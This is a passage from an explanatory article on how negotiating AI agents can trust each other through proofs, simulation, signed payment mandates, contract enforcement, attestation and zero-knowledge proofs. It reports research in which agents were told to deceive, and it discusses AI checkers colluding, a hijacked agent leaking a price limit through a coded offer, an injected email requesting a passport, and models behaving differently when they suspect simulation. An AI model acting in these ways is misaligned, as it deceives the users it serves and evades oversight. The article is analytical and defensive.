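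and if the function f grows fast enough, then there is a threshold above which the system proves p(k) for every k.

The theorem requires a proof system that can describe any computation, write a number k in roughly log k symbols, and use abbreviations. Proving that a proof exists may also take more characters than the proof itself, and f must grow faster than this expansion does when applied to lengths of around log k. Critch expects the expansion to be proportional to the proof's length in well-designed software. In that case f would only have to grow faster than log k, and a FairBot that searches up to k characters easily satisfies this. Below the threshold, the search can run out before it finds a proof, and two FairBots will then defect even though they would have cooperated with longer searches. If the two programs differ, Critch's guarantee also requires each one's search limit to grow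 with the length of the other's code.

Finding a proof takes far more computation than checking one. Critch and colleagues describe a search that tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, so the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With 64 symbols, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ strings of 100 characters. They note that two programs that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. A supplier could therefore publish the proof along with the code. The researchers also conjectured in 2022 that an ordinary home computer could run two such programs if they used smarter search methods.

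Duclaux and colleagues have since given the theory stronger mathematical support, using about 159,000 lines of code for Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. They did not run the search, which they call computationally impractical. Language models wrote most of the code, but Lean checks every step, so the proofs don't depend on the models' reliability.

Some cooperation is also hard to recognise. If the seller's program ships only because its search for something has failed, the buyer's program must prove that the search failed, and that proof may be too long for the buyer's limit. Duclaux and colleagues found pairs of programs whose behaviour depends on an unsolved problem about the length of such proofs. A user gains nothing from a cooperative program unless the other side can establish that it will cooperate. Critch and colleagues make the same point about "spaghetti code", which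 is too tangled to analyse. Both points are reasons to keep the programs short and plain.

### Running the other program

A program could also find out what the other will do by running it. If both programs simply do this, neither finishes, because the seller's program runs the buyer's, which runs the seller's, and so on. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this loop. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies that program's action.

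Two such programs always cooperate. Each level of simulation stops the chain with probability ε, so the chance of getting past *n* levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. Whichever program stops the chain does so by cooperating, and every level above copies it. If E is the expected number of runs, counting the first, then

E = 1 + (1 − ε)E, so E = 1/ε.

At ε = 0.05 that is 20 runs on average, and only about one chain in 170 goes beyond 100.

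The unconditional 5% is also a weakness, because a buyer who never pays would receive the bicycle one time in twenty, for an average gain of $20. That is less than the $50 he gets by cooperating, so he has no reason to cheat. If ε were above 12.5%, he would gain more by cheating. A smaller ε protects the seller better but lengthens the chain, which averages 100 runs when ε is 1%.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains how programs that simulate their opponents can also cooperate with programs that rely on proofs. Against a FairBot, the simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move. So if FairBot finds a proof that the simulating program will cooperate, both cooperate, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

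Tennenholtz showed that such programs can sustain nearly every outcome in equilibrium. The outcome only has to be feasible and give each player more than they could secure against a hostile opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) recounts this result and shows that programs that simulate each other can sustain all of these outcomes if they share a source of random numbers, but not all of them without it.

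### Which price?

That range is a problem for bargaining. Either party can secure a payoff of zero by walking away, so for each price between $300 and $400, some pair of programs supports it.

Suppose each program accepts $350 if it can prove that the other accepts $350. The five steps work with "accepts $350" in place of "ships" and "pays", so the two agree. But if the seller's program treats only $370 as fair and the buyer's only $350, neither can prove that the other will accept its price, because the other will refuse. Each side can see exactly what the other would do, but proofs don't settle how to split the $100 surplus, so the sale fails and the surplus is lost.

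The buyer could let his program accept $370 as a fallback. But the seller's program can read that fallback, so a seller who expects one has good reason to submit a program that insists on $370. Readable code can therefore favor the party whose program is less flexible. One response to such clashes is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off.

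Reading the other program is more useful for deciding what to disclose. Before mentioning that the buyer can collect the bicycle today, his program could prove that the seller's program would not respond by asking for more. The seller could still misstate her limit, because she types that number in herself.

The buyer still has to keep his $400 limit out of the code that the seller's program reads. Duclaux and colleagues' work on partial transparency suggests that he can hide the limit but must expose the rule that decides whether he pays. They prove that if both users can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the stable outcomes are the same as with no transparency. In the exchange by post, the buyer and seller would then not trade.

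Duclaux and colleagues also calculated how eight simple programs would fare in a population where successful ones spread. With full transparency, every starting mixture they simulated ended in complete cooperation. Less transparency generally meant less cooperation, except in narrow ranges near the bottom of the scale. The eight programs were a small, hand-picked sample, and adding two more lowered the share of mixtures that ended in complete cooperation to 97.5%. They also warn that this cooperation could be dangerous, since AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work might collude instead. Two sellers' agents could use the same proofs to keep prices high.

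### Language models as readers and authors

A language model can read a program's code and guess what it will do without a proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 programs that people had written for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers removed comments and disguised class names so that a label such as "TitForTat" couldn't give the answer away. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, getting 88% right. It still got 84% right when the researchers replaced nearly every name with a random string. Programs that used chance were harder to predict.

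These scores are impressive as a test of reading code, but a seller who relied on such predictions would make little profit or lose money. Suppose she ships a bicycle whenever a model predicts that the buyer's program will pay. If 88% of those predictions are right, she gains $50 on each of those sales and loses $300 on each of the rest, for an average gain of $8 a sale. At 84% she loses about $6 a sale. Newer models would probably do better, but a buyer who wanted to cheat would write code to fool them, which the test programs were not written to do.

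Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the open model Kimi K2 write their own programs. In each of ten stages, each agent saw its opponent's latest code and wrote a new Python program to play a ten-round game. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried more tricks but did not do much better than their opponents. The honest agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds.

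The programs inspected each other's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and moved towards variants of tit for tat, which repeats the opponent's last move. With ten rounds to play, a program can punish a defection in the next round, so it has little need to predict it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about repeated dealings than about two strangers exchanging a bicycle once. It also did not settle whether honesty wins in the long run. When the researchers projected which types would spread, both an all-honest and an all-deceptive population were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, about collecting coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over.

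### When the program is a neural network

All of this assumes that somebody can understand the code. Most negotiating agents run on language models, whose behaviour comes from billions of weights. Duclaux and colleagues say that weights could serve as a program in these games, and a company could hand over every number. But FairBot would need a proof that those numbers lead the agent to ship the bicycle, whatever was said in the conversation. Researchers can identify some of what goes on inside a network, but they cannot yet use this to prove how it will behave in every case. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the weights opaque, and give this as a reason for having language models write ordinary code that plays the game instead.

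Two agents could compare texts to check that they run on the same model with the same instructions, without needing to understand the weights. But a buyer and a seller have different instructions, and matching weights show only that the agents are alike, not that they are honest. The equality rule works for CliqueBot because cooperating with its copies is written into the text they share.

Simulation looks more promising, because it requires only the ability to run the other agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be prompts written by people and interpreted by language models. If both users relied on the same public model, they could exchange prompts instead of weights. But a prompt may well contain the user's limit, and a seller who could run the buyer's agent could also search it for weaknesses in private. A trial negotiation cost 80 cents in *Used Car Salesbots?*,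 so a chain of 20 would cost $16, a large share of a $100 surplus.

A language model might also recognise that it is being simulated, as it might recognise a test, and behave differently when the deal is real. Oesterheld's program relies on the simulated agent acting exactly as the real one would.

The proof can show that cooperation is likely rather than certain. Critch and colleagues describe programs that cooperate with probability *q* once they can prove that the other side cooperates with at least that probability. If their proof searches are long enough, two such programs both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, or 98% when *q* is 0.99. That would suit agents whose behaviour involves chance, but someone still has to prove the 99% figure, and nobody knows how to do that for a large neural network.

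A more practical design leaves the buyer's decisions to a small bargaining subroutine, a page of ordinary code that the seller's program can analyse. Her program can ignore the language model if nothing the model writes can change whether the buyer's agent accepts $350 or releases the payment. The buyer would then have to show that this code controls his payments and that he hasn't replaced it since her program analysed it.

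## The case for enforcing the terms from outside the agent

The seller doesn't need to read the buyer's program if the buyer's payment service refuses every payment the buyer has not authorised. On this view, nobody has to prove anything about the agent, which may be badly trained or controlled by a hidden instruction, as long as every step with consequences must pass a check that the agent cannot skip. Security engineers call this complete mediation. If a supplier replaces the language model, the testing record has to start again, but the payment service goes on refusing the same payments.

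### Signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary, predictable code to carry out every check. The checks apply to checkout mandates, which authorise the purchase of particular items, and to payment mandates, which authorise the payment for them.

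If the bicycle's seller traded through a marketplace that supported AP2, the sale would go as follows.

1. The buyer's agent drafts "open" mandates that set out his conditions: this bicycle, this seller, at most $400. A screen that no language model may control shows them to him and obtains a signature. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
2. The agents settle on $350, and the seller's software signs a checkout that lists the bicycle and the price.
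3. The buyer's agent signs "closed" mandates for that checkout. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from the checkout that would no longer match if anyone changed the price.
4. The seller checks the signatures, the hash and the conditions on the purchase. The companies that supply the card details, run the card network and process the payment check the amount.

A buyer who is present at the end can approve the closed mandates himself, which makes the open ones unnecessary.

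AP2 works alongside the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a wider standard for shopping by agents. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), the buyer's side signs the seller's complete checkout, including the seller's signature, so neither side can later substitute a different price. Once both sides agree to use mandates, UCP forbids the seller from completing a checkout without one.

The division into two mandates also helps the buyer keep his limit secret. The price cap belongs in the payment mandate, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* does not list the merchant among those who check it. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, but the conditions in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* cover only the permitted merchants and items. The seller can therefore verify that the buyer authorised the purchase without learning his $400 limit. This protection is weaker if one company does several of these jobs, as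 AP2 allows, because a marketplace that also processed payments could see the cap.

AP2 accepts an open mandate signed by either the buyer or an approved supplier of agents. If the supplier signs, the seller relies on it to have asked the buyer. Repeat purchases are another weak point. An agent must not present a second open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed, which should stop it from buying ten bicycles for a buyer who wants one. But this rule depends on the compliance of the agent, which AP2 does not trust, and each seller sees only her own sale. A payment company that kept track of earlier mandates could catch the second purchase.

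A mandate does not determine how the agent bargains. An agent that pays $400 to a seller who would have taken $350 passes every check. A mandate also does not cover anything said before the closed version exists, so the seller should keep her listing up until she receives that version, even if the buyer's agent has written "agreed". The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 does not specify how to resolve one, and the legal effect of these records is a separate question.

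The format is also new and still contains mistakes. AP2 defines the price range in whole cents, but its own example gives the maximum as 100.50. Software that read this figure as cents would cap the payment at about a dollar.

Adoption of AP2 is at an early stage. In its tracker, the software company Lumar rated adoption as "early pilots" on 28 July 2026 and found no verified production use by a third party. Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, a vendor's guide, lists more than 60 launch partners, including Mastercard and American Express. PayPal has described an earlier design with three kinds of mandate, but version 0.2 has two. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login, and AP2's developers say that FIDO working groups will continue the standardisation. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, warns that without a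 shared standard, companies will build incompatible payment systems for AI.

### A proof for every action

AP2's checkers can apply only rules that a program can evaluate on the spot, such as a price range or a list of merchants. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, aim to enforce any condition that the parties can state precisely. They build on George Necula's proof-carrying code (1997), in which a program arrives with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The untrusted side therefore does the hard work of finding the proof. Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof for each action an agent takes, so the agent never has to plan or justify the whole task in advance.

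The parties first sign a formal contract. It lists the tools the agent may use, such as "book a hotel" or "send a document", and describes everything each tool could cause. Its clauses define what must be true at every moment, and its goal defines what counts as finishing the job. It also specifies when the contract ends if the agent doesn't reach the goal, and who then gets the money.

The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sealed environment, and can act outside it only through the contract's tools. The Airlock holds the money, passwords and documents that the contract covers. Anyone may host it, because both parties check which software it is running before they sign.

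For each action, the Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove. Write C(s) for "the clauses hold in state s" and D(s, s′) for "this action could take the system from state s to state s′". For every state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove that

D(s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) holds whenever D(s, s′) does.

The second half means that no possible outcome breaks the contract, including the states the system passes through during the action. The first half rules out the case where the tool's description covers no outcomes for some situation, which would make the claim that every outcome is safe true but worthless.

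Suppose the buyer has authorised $400 in total and has committed $350 to the bicycle. His agent cannot prove that it is safe to book a courier who charges $30 but may add a $25 surcharge, because the total could reach $405. It can prove that booking a courier with a fixed price of $45 is safe, because the total would be $395. The $400 limit already covers delivery, so the contract needs no separate limit for it.

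Circumstances may change while the agent looks for a proof, so the proof also has to allow for changes during a stated window. If the agent takes longer than that, the proof expires. Meanwhile, the Airlock runs its own control routine, which can end the contract when the deadline approaches.

When a proof fails, nothing runs. The agent gets an error message, as a programmer does from a compiler, and can correct the proof or try something else. Ciliberto and colleagues give an invented example in which a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and arrange a visa. The family sets a budget of €2,000 and places the agency's separate €300 fee in escrow with the Airlock, which holds it until the job is done. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The proof fails because the contract requires a rating of at least 7 from an agreed AI model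 with a fixed prompt, and this hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, and when it asks again it gets the same recorded score.

Next, the agent receives an email telling it to send the family's passport to a stranger. The Airlock rejects that action too, because the contract allows the passport to go only to the consulate. It blocks both actions without detecting the commission or the attack. It also rejects a premature claim for the fee. After the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves that it has reached the goal, and the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family for approval. If the consulate had refused the visa, or 30 days had passed, the Airlock would have refunded the family.

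### Two guarantees and what they assume

The first guarantee is *commitment*. The clauses hold at every instant from the contract's start until it closes, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it submits. The second is *completion*. The contract ends in at most one of three ways: it is void because its starting conditions were not met, it settles after a proof that the agent reached the goal, or it terminates after a condition such as an approaching deadline. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. Neither guarantee ensures that a bank will finish the transfer.

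Both guarantees rest on four assumptions.

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The descriptions of the tools cover everything that can happen while a tool or the control routine runs.
- The control routine starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and never breaks them itself.
- The Airlock runs as designed.

These assumptions concern the system's records. To protect real money and bicycles from every possible agent, Ciliberto and colleagues add three more. The records must describe the world correctly, the clauses must provide the protection the parties wanted, and the agent must be able to act only through the Airlock. None of the seven requires the agent to be honest or competent, but the user must take care to satisfy the last one. If the buyer's card details are also stored in a browser that his agent can operate, the agent can pay without passing any check.

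The researchers have published the definitions and proofs in Lean 4, the proof-checking software that Duclaux and colleagues also used. Lean can confirm that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but not that a courier's computer system behaves as the contract describes. The method's usefulness is also untested. Even a safe action does not run without a proof, and nobody has yet measured how often agents find proofs in time or what it takes to write the contracts. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that an evaluation must count completed tasks, since a system that rejected everything would never break a clause. Their work so far covers only one agent under one contract.

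### Holding the money for the bicycle

Escrow changes the exchange by post, in which the buyer and seller each did better by holding back. Suppose they sign a contract that binds the seller's agent. The buyer deposits $350 with the Airlock, and the seller ships only after confirming it is there. If her agent proves by six on Saturday that the courier has reported delivery, the Airlock pays her. Otherwise it returns the money to the buyer.

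Keeping the bicycle used to gain the seller $350 if the buyer paid. Now it gains her nothing, while shipping still gains her $50. The buyer cannot keep his money once the bicycle has arrived, so he also gains $50, and neither agent had to read the other's code.

The contract also protects the seller when she fits the $25 child-seat mount, because the buyer cannot reopen a price they have both signed and he has already deposited. She could still lose if he refused the parcel, because the deadline would pass, he would get his refund, and she would be left with $275 after selling to the dealer for $300 and paying for the mount. A careful contract would prevent this by counting a refused delivery as a delivery.

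Escrow ties up money. This hardly matters for a bicycle, but holding the full price of a $40 million contract for 90 days at 5% interest would cost a firm about $490,000.

The more serious weakness is that the Airlock sees records, and the parties care about the facts behind them.

| What the system can prove | What depends on an outside report |
|---|---|
| The Airlock ordered payment to the seller | The money reached her account |
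| The courier's computer reported delivery | The parcel reached the buyer |
| The seller's agent submitted photographs on time | The photographs show this bicycle |
| The agreed AI model judged the frame sound | The frame has no crack |
| The seller signed a statement that she owns the bicycle | She owns it |

An honest courier's mistakes would not make the sale a bad one for the buyer. He gains $50 when all goes well and loses $350 if he pays for a bicycle that never arrives, so he still gains on average as long as fewer than 12.5% of delivery reports are false. A dishonest seller is harder to guard against, because she can make a true report misleading. If she mails a box of bricks, the courier correctly reports a delivery, and she keeps the bicycle and collects the $350.

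Enforcing the contract therefore requires evidence of what is in the box. The parties can appoint an expert, a person or an AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat the expert's verdict as final. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a party could present the evidence in a way that wins a favourable verdict, so they suggest testing the expert on misleading examples beforehand and limiting repeated attempts. Giving the buyer a day to object would let him report the bricks, but somebody would have to judge his objection. If his word alone were enough, he could keep a good bicycle and still take the refund. Before they sign, the parties can at least record who is responsible for each report and whether a deposit or insurance covers a false one.

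### Working out what to sign

The enforcement system needs a finished contract, and agents that haggle in prose do not produce one. Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pact* that a negotiation should end in a formal description that software can analyse and run. Their language, also called Pact, lets agents write down a proposed interaction and study it before they take part.

Pact extends choreographic programming, in which a single program describes who sends what to whom, and software splits it into a separate program for each party. Every message sent has a matching step at which another party receives it, so nobody waits forever for a message that no one was meant to send. In the standard example, a buyer names a book, the seller quotes a price, and the buyer accepts if the price is within his budget. Choreographic programming assumes that both parties run the programs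 they were given. The seller's program sends the book and then waits for the money, so a buyer who ran different code could get the book without paying.

Pact adds the parties' reasons. It marks where someone makes a free choice, such as the price. It also records what each party cares about, such as the quality of the book, and marks facts that neither controls, such as what that quality turns out to be. Together these define a formal game. The parties do not state how much they care, because Gopinathan and colleagues think no reasonable agent would report that honestly. Instead, each adds its own private estimates and calculates whether taking part is worthwhile.

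The researchers built a program that suggests how to play such games by having each party simulate the other to a limited depth. A buyer who reasons naively takes a high price as a sign of a good book. A seller who expects this charges a high price whatever the book's quality. As the buyer looks further ahead, he relies less on the price. By the same analysis, the bicycle buyer could conclude that an asking price of $390 is weak evidence of the frame's quality, and insist on an inspection clause before he signs.

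Pact is still preliminary. Gopinathan and colleagues have yet to prove that its translation into games is correct, and Pact does not enforce the resulting agreements. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that languages like Pact could be used to reach agreements that an Airlock could enforce, provided that the negotiated text determines the actual clauses and tools. They also propose AI "formalizers" that would draft the clauses, explain them in plain language and look for outcomes that satisfy the wording but nobody wants. ARIA, the British research agency, is funding work by Marro and colleagues on agents that design contracts and follow them. Automatic drafting and ready-made templates would matter most for small sales, such as a $350 bicycle, where hiring a specialist to write a formal contract would cost too much.

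### Lies and leaks during the talks

Outside checks work best for authority and performance, because both depend on signatures, payments and deliveries. They are much less effective for truthfulness and confidentiality. The seller's agent needs no mandate to write "the frame has never been repaired". If the buyer believes it and pays $350 for a bicycle worth less, the payment is within his authority. If his agent mentions the $400 limit and then pays $400, that payment also passes the check. The code guard in Liu's experiments had the same weakness.

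The Airlock can do somewhat better because it can treat sending a message as an action that needs a proof. A clause can list which documents may go to which recipients. In the travel example, the agent can have the passport sent to the consulate but never sees the passport's contents, so it cannot quote them to anyone.

Hiding the buyer's limit from his own agent works less well, because a proof must hold in every state consistent with what the agent can see. An agent that knows only that the limit is between $300 and $450 can prove that offering $300 is safe, but not $350. To offer more than $300, it has to know more about the limit, which it could then hint at in any message that allows free text. If the agent runs on a remote language model, the company hosting the model also receives everything the agent sends to the model, even when every action needs a proof.

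Defenders of outside enforcement can reply that the conversation itself could be restricted. A marketplace could accept only typed messages, which have a fixed kind and fixed fields, such as an offer with a price and a collection date, an acceptance, or a withdrawal. Without free text, an agent cannot accidentally reveal its user's limit in a sentence, and an attacker cannot hide instructions for the other side's language model in a field that takes only a number.

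Typed messages can also make lying more expensive. The format could include a signed yes-or-no answer to whether the frame has ever been repaired, and the contract could keep $100 of the price in escrow until an inspector has checked it. If a false answer raises the price by $40 but forfeits the $100 when discovered, lying loses the seller money on average whenever the inspector has more than a 40% chance of discovering the repair. The seller can still lie, and the buyer still depends on the inspector.

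Even when agents exchange only numbers, the pattern of an agent's concessions may reveal its limit, as it does with free text. A hijacked agent could also signal the limit deliberately, for example by offering $320.40, where the 40 cents stand for $400. Forcing all offers into steps of $5 would block that code, but the pattern of concessions could still reveal the limit. The marketplace also controls only the messages that pass through it, so two agents with email accounts can talk elsewhere.

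The main drawback is that the format cannot express some deals. Suppose the buyer would pay $60 for the child-seat mount, which costs the seller $25 to fit. If the format has no field for accessories, the agents cannot arrange the sale and the parties lose $35 of surplus. Designers can add fields as such cases come up, and a few dozen would probably cover most sales of used bicycles. But two firms negotiating a supply contract may need ordinary prose to discover which terms matter to them. They could still put the binding terms in typed messages, but the format would not stop their agents from lying or leaking private information in the prose beforehand.

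## The case for hardware and cryptographic proof of what ran

A proof that a bargaining program never reopens a price is no use to the seller if the buyer's agent is running a different program. She has the same problem when her own program analyses the buyer's code before the exchange by post, or when somebody else hosts the Airlock. In each case, the owner of the remote machine could have replaced the software she examined. On this view, evidence of what actually ran has to come first, because every other guarantee about software depends on it.

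Scaling Trust, which has nearly £50m from ARIA, is probably the largest programme built on this idea. It aims to let agents find counterparties, negotiate and make agreements securely, at scale and without intermediaries. The programme funds open-source tools and basic research. It is also building an Arena, a physical site in the UK where AI agents will run businesses that trade, make payments and operate machines, while hostile teams earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. The Arena will be the programme's main test and should open in early 2027.

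According to ARIA, secure hardware is practical today but gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, which still takes too much computation for many uses. ARIA would therefore use hardware where little money is at stake, and cryptography where the stakes are higher and the calculation is either light or worth a large overhead.

### Attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, meant to stop anyone, even the machine's owner, from reading or altering its contents. If the bicycle buyer runs his bargaining subroutine in one, the seller can check the subroutine as follows.

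1. She sends a fresh random number, so that the buyer cannot reuse an old answer.
2. As the program loads, the processor computes a hash of it, known as the measurement.
3. Inside the protected area, the program creates a cryptographic key for signing its offers.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the seller's random number and the public half of the program's key. It does this with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The signed bundle is the attestation.
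5. The seller checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. She then compares the measurement with the hash of code that she, or a reviewer she trusts, has read.
6. From then on, she accepts only offers that carry the program's signature.

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is any good. Software written to lie about a cracked frame would get an equally valid attestation. Step 5 provides all the reassurance, and it fails if nobody competent has read the code.

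The measurement also leaves out whatever the buyer types in after loading, which helps keep his limit private. His program offers *a* + *ct* dollars in round *t*, up to a last round *N*. The public code can refuse to start unless his settings meet the conditions of the earlier proof (*c* is at least zero, and *a* + *cN* is no more than his limit *L*). The seller then knows that the proof holds for this agent, which the small provable program could not show by itself, while the buyer's $400 limit stays inside the protected area.

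The buyer still controls the machine, however. He can cut its connection. He can also wait until the first copy accepts $350 and stops, then start a second copy with the same measurement and let it open at $265. Both attestations would be genuine. The seller is safe only if she holds him to the first copy's signature, preferably with his money already in escrow, so attestation works best alongside outside enforcement.

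The hardware is also vulnerable to physical attacks, which have weakened some of these devices. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) recommend adding evidence that the machine sits in a cloud data centre, where its user cannot touch it. A buyer who kept the machine at home could tamper with it to extract the secrets it holds.

### Proving an offer without showing the limit

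Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Before the talks, the buyer sends the seller a string of numbers computed from his settings. She cannot work out the settings from the string, and he cannot later produce different settings that match it. Cryptographers call this a commitment, though it commits him to the settings and not to a deal. With each offer, he sends a proof that the offer follows from those settings, the round and the declared rule.

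For the bicycle, he seals *a* = 250, *c* = 15, *N* = 10 and *L* = 400. At the start he proves that *c* is at least zero and that *a* + *cN* is at most *L*. In round 6 he offers $340 and proves that 340 equals *a* + 6*c* and that round 6 is no later than *N*. He could not produce a valid proof for dropping back to $325 in round 7.

Even with the proof, the seller can infer some secret values from the offers. After offers of $265 and $280, she can work out that *c* is 15 and *a* is 250, so only *N* and *L* remain secret. Under the earlier rule of five equal steps towards the limit, she could work out *L* as well.

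*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) gives a method simple enough to follow by hand. It seals a number one binary digit at a time, using two numbers, *g* and *h*, that both sides know. To seal a 0, the buyer sends the remainder when *g*^ρ is divided by a huge prime, where ρ is a secret random number chosen afresh for each digit. To seal a 1, the buyer uses *h* instead of *g*. The results look equally random, so the seller learns nothing from them.

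The buyer would need two exponents with *g*^ρ = *h*^ρ′ to open the same digit both ways, and from those he could calculate which power of *g* equals *h*. Nobody knows a feasible way to find that power for large enough primes, and much of the internet's security depends on the same difficulty. A powerful quantum computer could probably find it, but cryptographers have alternatives ready.

Canetti and colleagues use the example of a seller with a hidden price, but the same steps let the buyer prove that his sealed limit is at least $340.

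| Digit's value | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of 340 (public) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit of 400 (sealed) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limit is at least as large as the offer if, for every 1 in the offer, the limit has a 1 in the same column or in a column further left where the offer has a 0. The offer has four 1s. In the 256 column, both numbers have a 1. The other three meet the condition because the limit has a 1 in the 128 column, where the offer has a 0. So the buyer proves four statements of the form "at least one of these sealed digits is a 1". A standard procedure from 1994 can prove each statement without revealing which digit is a 1.

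The seller could have guessed that someone who offers $340 is willing to pay it, but now she can also link the offer to the sealed number. If the buyer's signed mandate contains the same seal, she can verify that the offer is within the agent's authority without seeing the $400 limit.

Such a proof establishes that $340 is the offer the rule gives, which matters more to the seller than what ran. Strictly speaking, it does not establish what ran, since the buyer could have worked out $340 on paper. The buyer also chose the sealed numbers and could have sealed $370 instead of $400, so the seller has no assurance that the sealed maximum is the most he would really pay.

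### What the proofs cost

Proving what a program this small did would probably take negligible computation. Canetti and colleagues estimate that their pricing examples could run on the buyer's and seller's smartwatches. The nearest measurement comes from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a system for proving calculations on a graphics processor. It takes 2.8 millionths of a second to prove that one step of a common hash function obeys its rules. Such a step involves hundreds of elementary operations, probably more than a round of the buyer's rule. However, that time covers only part of a full proof, and Solberg's proofs do not hide their inputs.

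Proving what a language model ran costs far more. *Sable* proves that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, produced a given reply from a given prompt. The proof for 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) takes 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor and costs about 6.4 cents. Across the three models Solberg tested, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Speed depends heavily on the proof system and the equipment. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that, on 32 processor threads, a proof for only 16 tokens took 104 seconds with the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. GPT-2 Large, the biggest of the three versions tested, took 526 seconds.

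If each turn in the bicycle sale used 4,096 tokens, ten proven replies would cost the buyer 64 cents and add about 15 minutes, which he could accept. But the seller has to see the buyer's prompt to check the proof, and that prompt contains his limit.

This kind of proof also makes the model less accurate. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly between machines. An exact proof needs exact arithmetic, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Its first choice of token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. On two Qwen3 models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic fell by less than two percentage points. Even so, a bargaining record that testers gathered on the original would not automatically apply to the version that *Sable* can prove.

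Anthropic's FlashProve comes closer to what two negotiators need because it hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it proves about 111 tokens a second on one processor for a model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. By default, each proof checks only one token. FlashProve does not check the random choices a model makes as it writes, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as a complete one. Keeping the weights secret also limits how many batches of proofs one sealed copy of the model can support. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial model services, removes that limit by masking each proof with fresh random numbers.

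Even a perfect proof of this kind would not make the model easier to understand. The seller would know that Qwen wrote the message, so she could rely on tests of Qwen. But in the supply-contract experiment, one figure in the instructions could decide who got most of the surplus. A useful proof would therefore have to cover the buyer's instructions without revealing them. For now it makes more sense to have a small program produce the offers and prove that it did, leaving the language model outside the proof.

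### Hidden rules with proven properties

Canetti and colleagues wanted to hide an entire rule as well as a single number. In economics, a "mechanism" is a rule that turns the parties' reports into an outcome, such as who gets the bicycle and at what price. Normally the designer publishes the mechanism so that others can check it and she cannot quietly change it, but a published price can reveal her costs.

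If a trusted go-between exists, it could keep the rule secret. The poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay to publish a poem, so he left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and invited the publisher to bid. The lawyer leaked the figure, which let the publisher bid exactly that amount.

In Canetti and colleagues' protocol, the designer of a mechanism needs no go-between. She sends the player a sealed copy of the mechanism with a zero-knowledge proof that it has certain properties. After the player makes his report, she announces the outcome and proves that the sealed mechanism produces it. Unless the player has implausible computing power or makes a very lucky guess, he learns practically nothing that an honest go-between would have kept from him.

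The most important properties are that nobody loses by taking part and that each party does best by reporting honestly. Suppose the seller secretly sets one price for a 50% chance of winning an item and a second price for the remaining 50%. A buyer gets the first 50% chance if half his reported value is at least the first price, and the remaining 50% if that amount is also at least the second price. If the prices are $200 and $100, a buyer who honestly reports a value of $350 gets nothing, because half of that is $175. If he claims $400 instead, he gets the item for $300 and gains $50. Honesty is best for every buyer only if the first price is no higher than the second, so the seller proves that this is true without revealing either price.

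The simpler hidden price suits the bicycle sale. The seller seals her price, the buyer names the most he would pay, and they trade at her price if it is no higher than his. His report cannot change the price, so he gains nothing by lying. She still has reason to seal a price above her own limit of $300. If she thinks his limit could be anywhere from $250 to $450, her most profitable price is $375. The buyer with a limit of $400 then gains $25, but a buyer with a limit of $350 would not get the bicycle, even though it is worth $50 more to him than to her.

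Secrecy also has a drawback for the counterparty. Canetti and colleagues point out that an employer could hire several people under hidden contracts that the employees cannot compare. A dealer could commit to a different hidden price for every customer and still truthfully prove to each one that honesty is the customer's best strategy.

### A mediator that deletes the talks

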